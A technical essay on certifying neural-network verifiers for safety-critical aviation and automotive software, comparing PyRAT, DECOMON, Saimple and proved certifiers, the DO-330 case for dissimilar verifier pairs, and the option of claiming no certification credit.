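Even with proof certificates, the company may depend on a research verifier's file reader and preprocessing. It could instead use a verifier whose developers intended it for safety-critical systems from the start.

The argument for building a verifier for certification from the start is that some guarantees are hard to add later. To protect its bounds against rounding errors, a verifier must round every operation in the safe direction, so a team that adds this protection late must revisit most of the arithmetic. It may also have to replace an algorithm, because some fast ones have no soundness proof. Alt-Ergo was quicker to qualify because its developers had kept the code close to its formal description.

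Three European tools are aimed at this market: PyRAT from the French state research organisation CEA, DECOMON from Airbus, and Saimple from the French company Numalis.

### PyRAT

CEA began developing PyRAT in 2019. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes it as a verifier based on abstract interpretation, which approximates all possible executions at once. PyRAT does this mainly with zonotopes, which represent each neuron as a fixed number plus multiples of shared "noise symbols" that can each take any value from −1 to 1.

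In the worked network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the input x is a single symbol, e₀. PyRAT's rule encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the gap between them:

h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5e₀ + 0.25e₁
h₂ = 0.25 − 0.5e₀ + 0.25e₂

e₀ cancels in the sum, leaving y = 0.5 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂. This lies between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 1.5 holds.

Constrained zonotopes are tighter because they also record that a ReLU's output is never below zero or below its input. Using these constraints requires solving an optimisation problem. Lemesle and colleagues chose not to pass it to an outside solver, because such solvers are often unsound with respect to exact arithmetic. Instead, PyRAT searches for multipliers itself, and any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, as in β-CROWN.

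On a CPU, PyRAT rounds every operation in the pessimistic direction, so its bounds account for its own rounding errors. It cannot control the rounding mode on a GPU, so this guarantee is lost there. Users can also switch off the pessimistic rounding to save time.

PyRAT reads ONNX and VNN-LIB files and supports fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. Its team's description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues also lists recurrent networks and transformers.

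On 186 ACAS Xu problems, PyRAT's best setting returned "holds" for 138, "violated" for 47 and "unknown" for one, in about 49 minutes on one processor thread. *PyRAT sails in to verify your neural networks*, the text of CEA's website for the tool, reports 292 seconds for proving all the ACAS Xu properties but does not list the settings. On an image classifier with 2.5 million parameters, PyRAT proved 32 of 100 robustness properties and refuted 12. Those runs used a GPU, so they lacked the rounding guarantee.

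#### Industrial uses

The engineering company Technip Energies has a small network that detects failed mooring lines on offshore platforms. PyRAT proved all four of its safety properties in about 95 seconds by splitting. It took 6 seconds when it passed an exact MILP version of the problem to Gurobi, but that verdict also depends on Gurobi. CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* also mentions a Renault system that inspects welds. Engineers in the French research programme Confiance.ai trained image classifiers to be easier to verify. The classifiers reached 95% accuracy, and PyRAT proved them robust to small changes on more than 90% of the test images.

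The work with Airbus came closest to certification. ACAS Xu's original lookup table is a complete specification, so the verifier can check region by region that the network's advisory is one the table allows. A few properties such as Property 3 would cover only a fraction of what the network does. PyRAT checked versions of the networks that calculate mostly with 8-bit integers, as embedded hardware often does. Airbus then produced a hybrid system that uses the networks only where PyRAT has verified them, with the table presumably handling the rest. Airbus also presented a certification approach based on the draft standard ED-324.

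A hybrid system of this kind could raise the verifier's qualification level. If the airborne software contains a list of verified regions, a false "holds" result adds a wrong entry to that list. An authority could argue that the verifier's output has become part of the airborne software, which would put the verifier under criterion 1. It would then need TQL-1 at level A and TQL-3 at level C, instead of TQL-4 or TQL-5.

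Lemesle and colleagues do not report that PyRAT itself has been qualified. The outside assessments they cite are PyRAT's competition placings and a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, on which it was one of two tools assessed as correct.

PyRAT is closed source, although CEA offers a free licence for research and teaching. The lack of source access matters little at TQL-5, but at TQL-4 the company would need CEA's cooperation, because it could not work out the tool requirements from the code.

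### DECOMON

DECOMON is an open-source library that computes bounds for networks built in Keras, a machine-learning framework. *Introducing DECOMON* (Ducoffe, 2025) shows how the library turns each layer of a network into a matching layer that computes bounds. DECOMON can pass constant or linear bounds forwards, or linear bounds backwards. For the backward method, it gets the bounds on each nonlinear layer's input from a forward pass or from further backward passes on parts of the network.

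This is bound propagation without branch and bound, so the result is either "robust" or "maybe robust". The name of a companion program, Keras2Marabou, suggests that Airbus engineers can send the harder cases to Marabou.

DECOMON accepts more shapes of input region than most verifiers, including boxes, balls and any region defined by a list of corner points. Ducoffe also describes a probabilistic mode, which extends the proved distance by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.5 with at least 99.99% confidence. A company could not report such a result as "holds", because a small chance of a violation remains.

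Ducoffe's examples include runway detection and regression networks that must not overestimate a value. DECOMON's bounds can also be used in training, as part of the loss. The Toulouse AI institute ANITI (2024) reported that this lowered "fooling rates" by 5–10% compared with earlier models. An error in DECOMON matters less in training, as long as someone verifies the finished network separately.

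In the documentation for its *Decomon* library, Airbus says it hopes to promote "formal certification of neural networks into safety critical systems". In machine learning, however, "certified" usually means only that a program has proved a bound, and an aviation authority need not have reviewed the network.

Neither the introduction to decomon's documentation nor Ducoffe's talk mentions tool qualification or protection against rounding. The talk's installation instructions point to a development branch called "refactor", so engineers who followed them on different days could have installed different code. Ecosyste.ms' *decomon* lists four releases, and a company would have to choose one and archive it. The advantage of decomon over PyRAT is its open MIT licence, under which a company can read and document the code.

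### Saimple

*Saimple, Static Analyzer for AI Validation* describes Numalis' commercial tool Saimple as based on abstract interpretation and available online or on the customer's own computers. The company's slides list convolutional, recurrent and residual networks, object detectors, support vector machines and decision trees among the supported models. For each input, Saimple encloses all the perturbed versions in one mathematical shape, passes that shape through the network, and reports whether the whole output shape stays within the right class.

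Numalis makes the strongest claims of the three developers. In the slides, it claims to "enable certification" and to ensure compliance with ISO/IEC 24029, a series of standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks. According to the entry for Saimple at the World AI Cannes Festival, the tool matches part 2 of the series well because Numalis's chief executive is the editor of that part. This role is evidence of expertise, but it also means that the company helped write the standard it claims to meet. ISO/IEC 24029 covers how to assess a network, so following it would not qualify the tool under DO-330 or ISO 26262.

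The slides also list research projects, including MLEAP, which studied how to apply EASA's guidance on certifying machine learning. Taking part in such a project does not mean EASA accepted the tool. The product page and slides do not mention any tool qualification or explain which shapes Saimple uses or how it handles rounding.

Saimple can generate an audit report automatically. An assessor might find the report useful as a record of how engineers tested the network, but it contains no evidence that the analysis was correct.

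### Verifiers with proved code

A stronger way to design a verifier for certification is to prove its code correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* using Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks each function against the guarantees the programmer has written for it.

Their program handles only local robustness, and it uses a simpler method than bound propagation. Suppose the network's top class leads another class by m, and the lead can change by at most L for each unit that the input moves. If m is greater than Lε, no input within distance ε of the original can put the other class ahead. The program calculates L by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input.

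This method gives a loose bound on the worked network. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the output layer adds the two numbers, which can stretch them by another √2. L is therefore 2, although y never changes faster than x does. Since y = 0 at x = 0, the method gives y ≤ 2 for inputs within 1 of 0, which is no better than interval propagation. The method works well only on networks trained to have a small L.

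Tobler and colleagues started from an unproved program by Leino and colleagues and had to change its algorithm to complete the proof. To estimate how much each layer can stretch its input, the older program used a method that approaches the true value from below, so its answer could be too small. The new program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above, and calculates with exact fractions.

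Tobler and colleagues also found errors in the older code. One made the program accept any output whose scores were all equal, at any distance ε. Another appeared in networks with very small weights. They rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier, leaving its behaviour essentially the same. The older program then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. Attacks at that distance succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had accepted.

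The Dafny proof establishes that whenever the program accepts an output, every input that produces that output is robust, provided the network calculates exactly. The proof assumes a few standard facts from linear algebra, and its users have to trust Dafny and its compiler. The specification starts from a network already in memory, so it does not cover whether the program reads the network correctly from a file.

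The proved program is almost as precise as the older, unproved one. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, it accepted 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the older program. Calculating the constants took 20 minutes for the largest network, which had 1,664 hidden neurons, and hours for a network for larger colour images. Once the constants are ready, each output takes about 8 milliseconds.

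The ACAS Xu company could not use this program. It requires networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add to each weighted sum, but ACAS Xu networks have bias terms. Property 3 also sets a condition on the advisory across a large region of inputs, while the program only checks whether the top class changes within a certain distance of a known point.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) presents a successor to the Dafny program that handles bias terms and also accounts for rounding in the network. Murray found that some of the Dafny program's guarantees fail when the network runs in ordinary limited-precision arithmetic, which the Dafny proof does not cover. The new theory has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, but the program itself is about 2,000 lines of unproved Python. Murray tested it against the Dafny program's results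 on three networks. The time needed to calculate the constants for the colour-image network fell from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds, mainly because the new program does the heaviest arithmetic in hardware.

Murray's version resembles what aviation already expects, with a proof of the method for DO-333 and tests of the code for tool qualification. Murray developed the proof and the program with AI tools and audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorems. Rocq checks every step of the proof regardless of who wrote it, but the Python code has no equivalent check.

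For bound propagation, the closest equivalent is the unfinished Lean work in *TorchLean*.

### What CompCert's proof saved

CompCert is the main precedent for taking a proved program through aviation qualification. Applicants do not normally qualify a compiler, because testing the compiled program also checks the compiler's output. They would qualify one to drop some of those tests.

According to the vendor's announcement in Aerospace Innovations, proofs about the source code can now replace certain tests of the compiled code, including some that check it against its low-level requirements. This works even when the compiler optimises the code. The saving is substantial because optimisation is a common reason to doubt that a property of the source survives compilation.

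The proof did not remove the need for qualification, and the vendor still sells a qualification support kit. The announcement gives no TQL or estimate of effort, so it is unclear how many DO-330 objectives the proof helped to satisfy. CompCert had also been in commercial use for many years and already been through qualification under IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear power plants.

A neural network verifier must never report that a property holds when it doesn't, a requirement at least as easy to state as a compiler's. A verifier's developer has less to gain than a compiler's from proving that the tool meets its requirement. Proving a compiler correct earns credit that testing it could hardly justify, but TQL-5 requires only testing for a verifier, so an unproved verifier can earn the same credit as a proved one.

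### What design for certification has produced

Building a verifier for certification considerably limits its speed and scale. PyRAT's rounding guarantee is available only on a CPU, and the largest network that the proved Dafny program handled had fewer than 2,000 hidden neurons, far fewer than the largest image classifiers in VNN-COMP 2026. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much work as writing it. By that estimate, proving α,β-CROWN correct would take about as much work as writing it ten more times, not counting the work for its GPU libraries. AI tools like those Murray used may reduce this work.

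The benefit in paperwork is smaller than the phrase "built for certification" suggests. An assessor would find these starting points in the published material:

| What an assessor would look for | Closest published equivalent |
|---|---|
| Soundness argument for the method (DO-333) | PyRAT's formulas for its bounds; the Dafny and Rocq proofs |
| Tool operational requirements (TQL-5 and above) | PyRAT's description of its inputs, options and possible answers |
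| Tool requirements for every function (TQL-4) | The Dafny specifications, for the functions they cover |
| Architecture (TQL-4) | An outline of PyRAT's main components |
| Tests linked to requirements | Benchmark results, without links to requirements |
| Development under a safety standard (ISO 26262) | Nothing reported for any of these tools |

CEA or Numalis may share further documents with customers. Without those documents, a company would have to qualify PyRAT or Saimple much as it would a university's verifier.

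PyRAT on a CPU would still be a sensible choice for the ACAS Xu company. The networks are small enough for it, Airbus has already worked through a similar case, and the company would have a better answer when the authority asks about rounding. But the company would have to write the operational requirements itself and specify in them that the tool must run on a CPU with safe rounding switched on.

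## The case for comparing dissimilar verifiers

A company that uses a single verifier, such as PyRAT, trusts that program for every verdict. It could instead run a second verifier, written by other people, and accept "holds" only when both programs return it. The company would then accept a false "holds" only if both programs were wrong about the same problem.

Comparing dissimilar verifiers provides evidence for each verdict, as proof certificates do, but it also works for networks that certificates do not yet cover. If the two verifiers read the network file with separate code, the comparison can also catch errors in reading the file.

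The value of the comparison depends on how often the two verifiers fail together, and shared components can make that much more common. Suppose, for illustration, that each verifier wrongly returns "holds" for one false property in a thousand. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one in a million. If a tenth of each verifier's errors came from a library they share, both would be wrong on about one in ten thousand, a hundred times as often.

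### Section 11.5 of DO-330

Section 11.5 of DO-330 covers alternative methods for tool qualification, in which an applicant who knows the required TQL meets the standard's objectives through activities the standard does not describe. It gives dissimilar tools as an example but does not define what credit they earn or at which TQLs. According to Pothon, authorities may therefore differ on both points.

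Members of the Forum for Aeronautical Software disagreed about it too. They could not reach a consensus and withdrew their proposed paper, so Pothon published his own analysis in 2015, with contributions and reviews from people at Airbus and AdaCore.

Two years later, the Forum for Aeronautical Software concluded in *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017) that dissimilar tools are not an alternative method, although the standard uses them as an example of one. Using them changes which tools need qualification and at what TQL, and the applicant then meets the normal objectives for the new level. Pothon had argued the same. But the forum's paper does not name the levels, so those below are one expert's opinion.

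### What two tools could earn

Under ARP4754A, the guidelines for developing aircraft systems, designers can sometimes develop two dissimilar, independent items at level B each where a single item would need level A. By analogy, two dissimilar tools at TQL-2 might replace one at TQL-1.

Pothon rejects the analogy. Both versions of dissimilar airborne software are on the aircraft, and either can contribute to a failure. Dissimilar tools only change the process that produces one piece of software, and many tool errors, such as a crash, do no harm to safety. He therefore works out the levels from the qualification criteria:

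| Claim | Software level | One tool | Two dissimilar tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 2 (replaces other checks) | A or B | TQL-4 | TQL-5 for both |
| Criterion 2 (replaces other checks) | C or D | TQL-5 | TQL-5 for at least one |
| Criterion 3 (no other checks dropped) | All | TQL-5 | TQL-5 for at least one |

Under criterion 3, a second tool does not reduce the qualification work. Unqualified tools earn no credit, however many are used, which Pothon writes as "n x 0 = 0". Cofer considered two model checkers that check each other's output. He asked whether either needs qualification and answered "Probably".

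Pothon mentions one exception, which is that authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified tools for simple, repetitive jobs such as comparing two files. Engineers use these tools so widely that qualification tests would be unlikely to find anything new. Tests might well miss errors in a neural network verifier too, but a verifier has no comparable record of use.

Comparing dissimilar verifiers helps more under criterion 2. If the ACAS Xu networks were level A software, the company could use two university verifiers to justify dropping tests, without asking either university for the developer documents that TQL-4 requires. Pothon defines dissimilar tools as meeting the same operational requirements, so the company could largely use one requirements document and one set of tests for both. It would still have to install both verifiers, run the tests on each and analyze each one's known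 problems.

Pothon also sets conditions. Both tools must perform the same verification, so the company cannot give half of the input region to each. The tools must be unable to change each other's output, which needs particular care if they run on the same workstation. The company must explain the dissimilarity in its Plan for Software Aspects of Certification and discuss it with the authority early.

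He expected the benefit to be small because few commercial tools fell under criterion 2. Neural network verifiers are more plentiful, with 13 in VNN-COMP 2026, so availability is less of a problem. The software level is a bigger obstacle, because the reduction helps only at levels A and B, which the first issue of ED-324 excludes.

A car company might gain more, because under ISO 26262 it could argue that the second verifier is likely to catch the first one's errors, which might support TD1 and therefore TCL1. Since each verifier checks the other, the same argument could remove the need to qualify either, whereas Pothon concluded the opposite for aviation. An assessor would probably want strong evidence that the verifiers are dissimilar before accepting this.

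### What today's verifiers share

The tool descriptions collected by Ladner and colleagues show how much the programs in VNN-COMP 2026 have in common. The table below omits SobolBox, whose "holds" verdicts are based on sampling rather than proof, and Agate, which its developer describes as a work in progress. The entry for PyRAT's framework comes from *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. The last column gives the number of "holds" verdicts in the main track.

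| Tool | Method | Framework | Solver | Notable overlap | "Holds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation, branch and bound | PyTorch | Gurobi for some problems | auto_LiRPA | 1,982 |
| vibecheck | Bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, branch and bound | Not named | Gurobi | Same authors as nnenum | 1,947 |
| NeuralSAT | Bound propagation, clause learning | PyTorch | Gurobi | auto_LiRPA | 1,639 |
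| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | PyTorch on GPU | Its own, or Gurobi | None named | 1,586 |
| NNV | Star sets | MATLAB | Not named | Same team as n2v | 1,028 |
| Bright | Bound propagation, branch and bound | JAX | Gurobi | α,β-CROWN's published methods | 1,026 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | MATLAB | Not named | None named | 878 |
| ACT | Abstract execution, branch and bound | PyTorch | Gurobi (optional) | None named | 799 |
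| nnenum | Star sets | Python on CPU | GLPK, or Gurobi | Same authors as vibecheck | 683 |
| n2v | Star sets, zonotopes | PyTorch | HiGHS | Successor to NNV | 632 |
| SuperSimple | Bound propagation only | PyTorch | None | auto_LiRPA | 544 |

The clearest overlap is auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, searches for a counterexample and then calls the same library. If auto_LiRPA computes a wrong bound, both verifiers can return the same false "holds". NeuralSAT's bounding step is also built on this library.

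At least six of the 11 tools can use PyTorch, and seven can call Gurobi. Bright's team wrote its code in JAX, another machine-learning framework, but both JAX and PyTorch use Nvidia's CUDA software when they run on Nvidia GPUs. Two tools can therefore use different frameworks and still share CUDA.

Verifiers can also overlap less visibly by sharing authors. n2v reimplements the MATLAB tool NNV in Python, but the same team wrote both and could repeat a misunderstanding. Vibecheck is harder to judge because Claude wrote it and was presumably trained on public code that may include other verifiers. FAQ D.7 of DO-330 suggests separate development staff as one way to avoid common errors, but that does not settle whether an AI model familiar with another verifier's code counts as separate.

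Verifiers also become more alike over time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that nnenum's developers had added bound propagation similar to CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN. A company comparing two verifiers would therefore have to repeat its analysis of their shared parts whenever it updated either one.

### A pair that fails

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT look like a natural pair. They come from different universities, both are fast, and they search differently. NeuralSAT borrows clause learning from SAT solvers, so when a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it records the reason and avoids similar combinations later. A company could present this as the "dissimilar technical approach" that FAQ D.7 accepts.

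In *NeuralSAT*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer compared NeuralSAT with α,β-CROWN on 12 benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2024. NeuralSAT proved 1,296 properties and refuted 981, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,298 and refuted 982. The counts were identical on ten of the benchmarks. This close agreement doesn't show that both verifiers are correct, because two verifiers with the same fault would also agree this closely.

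The pair fails Pothon's test because both programs use Python, PyTorch, Gurobi and auto_LiRPA. If auto_LiRPA dropped the constant from the upper line, like the faulty program in the worked example, both verifiers could return "holds" for the false property y ≤ 0.8. Here, each program's initial search for counterexamples would find x = 1. In a large network, the violation might occupy a tiny part of the region, and both searches could miss it.

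The difference in search method would probably not help the ACAS Xu company either. NeuralSAT splits input ranges when a network has few inputs, and α,β-CROWN can too, so the two programs would do much the same calculation on these networks.

### A pair that passes

α,β-CROWN on a GPU and NNV on a CPU are a better pair. A team at the University of Illinois develops α,β-CROWN in Python, and a team at Vanderbilt University develops NNV in MATLAB. Their methods differ as well. NNV uses star sets, which describe all the values a layer can produce as a fixed point plus multiples of several symbols, with linear constraints on the symbols. It passes these sets forward through the network and, in its exact mode, splits a set wherever a ReLU can change sign. For y = |x|, it would split at x = 0, find that y reaches 1 on each half, and refuse to return "holds" for y ≤ 0.8.

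The company would still have to configure the tools carefully:

- It should keep α,β-CROWN on the GPU, because MATLAB and the CPU version of PyTorch commonly use the same Intel library for matrix arithmetic.
- It should find out which linear-programming solver NNV calls and make sure that α,β-CROWN does not use it.
- It should switch off NNV's conformal prediction method, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

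Even then, the two programs start from the same ONNX and VNN-LIB files, so a mistake in either file affects both. Separate parsers give some protection against misreading the files, but standardization may weaken that protection. According to Ladner and colleagues, tool developers had to write their own parsers for the first version of VNN-LIB, while the version released in 2026 comes with parsers for several languages. These should reduce misreadings, but two verifiers that use the same parser will also share its bugs.

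Pothon's test may be stricter than necessary here. It would cast doubt on pairing α,β-CROWN with PyRAT because both use Python, although different teams wrote them and PyRAT can run on a CPU without an outside solver. A fault in the Python interpreter that produced the same false "holds" in both seems far less likely than a fault in a shared bounds library. The company could reasonably argue for this pair, but PyRAT's source is closed, so it would need CEA's help to show which libraries PyRAT uses, even though using dissimilar tools was supposed to make the developer's data unnecessary.

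### When the verdicts differ

If one verifier returns "holds" and the other returns a counterexample that the company confirms by replaying it, the first verifier made an error, which puts its other "holds" verdicts in doubt.

Some counterexamples will be borderline. VNN-COMP 2026 accepted a counterexample as proof of a violation only if the input was inside the region and ONNX Runtime's output violated the property exactly. If the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that reported it still got full points, but the result did not count against a tool that returned "holds". A company should be more cautious and treat a borderline result as unresolved, because the aircraft's computer may round differently.

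More often, one tool will return "holds" and the other "unknown". The second tool has not contradicted the first, but only one tool has verified the property. Under Pothon's scheme, the company cannot use the "holds" verdict to drop tests at level A or B unless it qualifies the first tool at TQL-4.

For ACAS Xu, unconfirmed verdicts may be rare. Duong and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN proved 139 of the 186 problems in the competition's benchmark and refuted the other 47. PyRAT's best setting left only one of the 186 "unknown". However, α,β-CROWN proved only 78 with its default settings, so a company that did not tune it would have had 61 more unconfirmed verdicts.

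On larger networks, requiring a dissimilar tool to confirm each result leaves more results unconfirmed. NNV returned 1,028 "holds" verdicts in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, so it could have confirmed at most 52% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Vibecheck could have confirmed up to 98%, but its independence is harder to establish. The competition's time limits were short, such as 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, but a company could allow days.

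The company should decide in advance how to handle an "unknown" result. If it kept trying new verifiers until one returned "holds", a false property would have more chances to pass. A safer rule is to name both tools in the plan, set a time limit, and let the slower tool split the input region into smaller boxes. If both tools return "holds" for 97 of 100 boxes, the company can claim the reduced credit for those 97 and keep all the simulated encounters that enter the other three.

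## The case for claiming no certification credit

A company can use a verifier without claiming certification credit for its "holds" verdicts, instead of seeking that credit by qualifying the verifier, checking its certificates or comparing it with a second verifier. Its engineers run the verifier throughout development and fix the faults it finds, but they still carry out every test, review and analysis they would have done without it. Because the verifier replaces none of that work, it needs no qualification.

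Wagner and colleagues report that formal tools are effective at finding defects in avionics. In *FM@Collins*, slides on formal methods at Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2019) answers "Maybe" to whether the company should use formal methods to satisfy certification objectives. He says the real reason to use them is cost, because the tools automate tedious reviews and tests and catch design errors before they lead to rework or reach service. Catching errors early saves money with or without credit, but automating a required test saves money only if the authority accepts the result. One of Cofer's examples of the second kind is a Collins tool that reviews crew alerting designs and generates tests. It went into certification use in 2018 and saved $1.5 million on one program.

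### The credit each verdict can carry

An engineer doesn't need to trust the verifier when it returns "violated", because they can run the network on the counterexample and check the output. If the output breaks the requirement, the company has an ordinary failed test. After the engineers correct the network, they can add the same input to the test suite and earn credit for it like any other test, because credit depends on the requirement and the recorded result, not on where the input came from.

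*Verification of the learned model*, University of York guidance on assuring machine learning, suggests using counterexamples to improve the training data and the training itself. An input used in training is a weak test afterwards, so the company should also test new inputs near it.

A "holds" verdict from an unqualified verifier carries no certification credit. Engineers can still use it to choose between candidate networks or to decide where extra tests would be most useful, but dropping a test because of it would be claiming credit. A test team could do this without noticing, by writing fewer tests for a region after seeing "holds" for most of it. The company can prevent this by settling the test plan before anyone runs the verifier on the final network.

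An "unknown" verdict carries no credit even if the verifier is qualified. Tools for ordinary code have the same problem. MathWorks' *Using Qualified Tools in a DO-178C Development Process* (2024) describes Polyspace Code Prover, which colours a line of code green if it has no run-time error, red if it has a proven one, and orange if it has a possible one, which may need manual analysis. An engineer can often read an orange line and see why it is safe. An engineer can't do this for a region of a neural network, because the output depends on thousands of weights at once, so the company needs another activity to cover any region the verifier leaves "unknown".

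### Timeouts and incomplete verifiers

A verifier that used only interval propagation on the worked network would return "unknown" for both y ≤ 1.5, which is true, and y ≤ 0.8, which is false. A timeout in branch and bound is just as uninformative, because a counterexample may or may not lie in the pieces of the region that the verifier has not settled.

Splitting the region at x = 0 would turn the first "unknown" into "holds", and a search for counterexamples would turn the second into "violated". A company that replaces a complete verifier with an incomplete one loses answers like these, but its remaining answers are just as reliable if the bounds are correct.

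In VNN-COMP 2026, SuperSimple, which never splits a region, settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, while α,β-CROWN settled all of them. No tool contradicted SuperSimple on these problems, although the organisers penalised 14 of its results on another benchmark. Of the 94 problems that SuperSimple left "unknown", α,β-CROWN proved 85 and found counterexamples for nine, so a company that treated "unknown" as a probable "holds" would have missed nine violations.

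Complete verifiers also leave properties undecided when they run out of time. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues report running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. The properties covered 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers trained to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 properties, or 5%.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Classifier | Proved robust | Timed out | Highest possible total |
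|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The last column counts every timeout as a property that holds. In the first pair, the timeouts make it impossible to tell which classifier is more robust. The wide one is proved robust on 60.28% of the images and could be robust on up to 74.61%, while the standard one is proved robust on 66.04% and could be robust on up to 72.62%.

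α,β-CROWN's winning total of 3,164 in the competition's main track left 209 of the 3,373 problems unsettled. Five image-classification benchmarks account for 190 of those 209, and ACAS Xu for none.

Network size is a poor guide to where verification will leave gaps. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for statistical certification partly by claiming that formal verification is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That limit no longer holds, since α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But it left 77 of 200 problems unsettled on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Some of the 18 problems allowed only one pixel to change, while the transformer problems, whose proposers had removed the easy ones, allowed every pixel to change.

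### When 90% of the region is proved

Suppose a company divides a network's operating region into 1,000 boxes of equal volume and gives the verifier an hour for each. It returns "holds" for 900 boxes and "unknown" for 100. An applicant claiming no credit could write:

> During development we ran the verifier on Requirement 12. It returned "holds" for 900 of 1,000 boxes and "unknown" for the 100 boxes listed in Appendix B. We claim no certification credit for these results. The tests and reviews in the verification plan cover the whole region.

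With a qualified verifier, the applicant could also claim that the requirement holds for every input in the 900 boxes. Whether or not the verifier is qualified, the applicant could not claim that the network is 90% safe, because the 90% is a share of the region's volume and encounters are not spread evenly over it. The unproved boxes are also likely to lie where the network is close to breaking the requirement, because small margins are harder to prove.

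If the company claims no credit, its tests already cover the 100 boxes, and it would be sensible to add more there. If it claims credit for the 900, it can give the verifier more time or smaller boxes for the other 100, keep all the tests that enter them, or stop the aircraft from using the network there and hand control to another function.

That other function can be a lookup table, as it presumably is in the hybrid system from Airbus. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work of this kind on the horizontal part of ACAS Xu. That work divided a reduced input space into 304,000 boxes. The system stored table entries only for the boxes that the verifiers could not confirm, and those entries took up at most 162 kilobytes. This design relies on the verifiers wherever the network stays in control, so it needs credit for their "holds"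 verdicts.

Christensen and colleagues used exhaustive testing instead of a verifier. They compared networks with the tables for two simplified collision-avoidance systems at every point on the tables' grid. Their best networks were right for at least 97% of the data, and a small table supplies the other answers. This method is possible only because the grid is finite, and its guarantee does not extend to inputs between the grid points. The program that makes the comparison may need qualification too, but it only has to check whether two advisories match.

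#### Choosing after seeing the results

A sound verifier's "holds" verdict is equally true whether the company chose the box before or after the run. But choosing afterwards can give a misleading picture of the whole region, and there are several ways to do it:

- **Regions.** The company could redraw the operating region to leave out the 100 boxes and report that it had proved 100%. This is legitimate only if something on the aircraft enforces the new limits.
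- **Timeouts.** A company that tolerates "unknown" but has to act on "violated" has a reason to stop early. If the verifier needs 40 minutes to find a counterexample, a limit of 10 minutes hides it.
- **Properties.** If y ≤ 0.8 fails, the company could try y ≤ 0.9 and then y ≤ 1. The last one passes, but only because the company has changed the requirement to fit the network.

The benchmark built from the 60,000 robustness properties shows how much selection can change the share a verifier leaves unsettled. It contains 60 of them, chosen to cover a range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 unsettled, or 37%, compared with 5% of the full set. Part of the increase comes from shorter time limits, which averaged six minutes. The benchmark was meant to be hard, and its selection method was explained. An applicant could lower the share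 by picking easy properties without saying so.

The company should therefore record the regions, properties, time limits and verifier settings before the first run on the final network. It should also keep a log of every run and give a reason for each later change.

### The low-criticality route

Claiming no credit is easiest for level D software, whose failure would only inconvenience the crew. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) reviewed the DO-178C objectives and concluded that a neural network can meet all the level D objectives under the existing standards.

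At higher levels, DO-178C expects developers to trace requirements through the design to the code, but nobody can trace an individual weight to a function of the network. The standard also expects them to measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. A network's code is a short sequence of multiplications and additions, so a single random input can exercise all of it without revealing much about the network's behaviour.

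Dmitriev and colleagues avoid the first problem by training the network as part of system design. The trained network serves as the low-level requirements from which programmers write the code. At level D, DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage. The developers still have to write high-level requirements in ordinary text, test the program against them, and review whether the tests cover each one. They also have to avoid storing the weights in a separate parameter file, because DO-178C would require them to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file.

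Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, tried this on a hypothetical system that finds runway signs in camera images and reads them aloud to the pilot. They generated about 1,000 images with a flight simulator, selected 500 for the final dataset, kept 30% of those for testing, and added about 50 real frames from taxiing videos. They also tested poor lighting and objects that had text but were not signs. The network had to detect at least 95% of signs correctly, and it detected more than 99%. Peer review covered the requirements, the training data and the match between tests and requirements.

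The case study did not use a neural network verifier, so a company could add one to find faults without changing the certification evidence. The study is weaker as a precedent because its tests ran on an ordinary computer and no authority assessed the result. The test set was also small. Even with no failures on 200 images, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.5% for images of the same kind.

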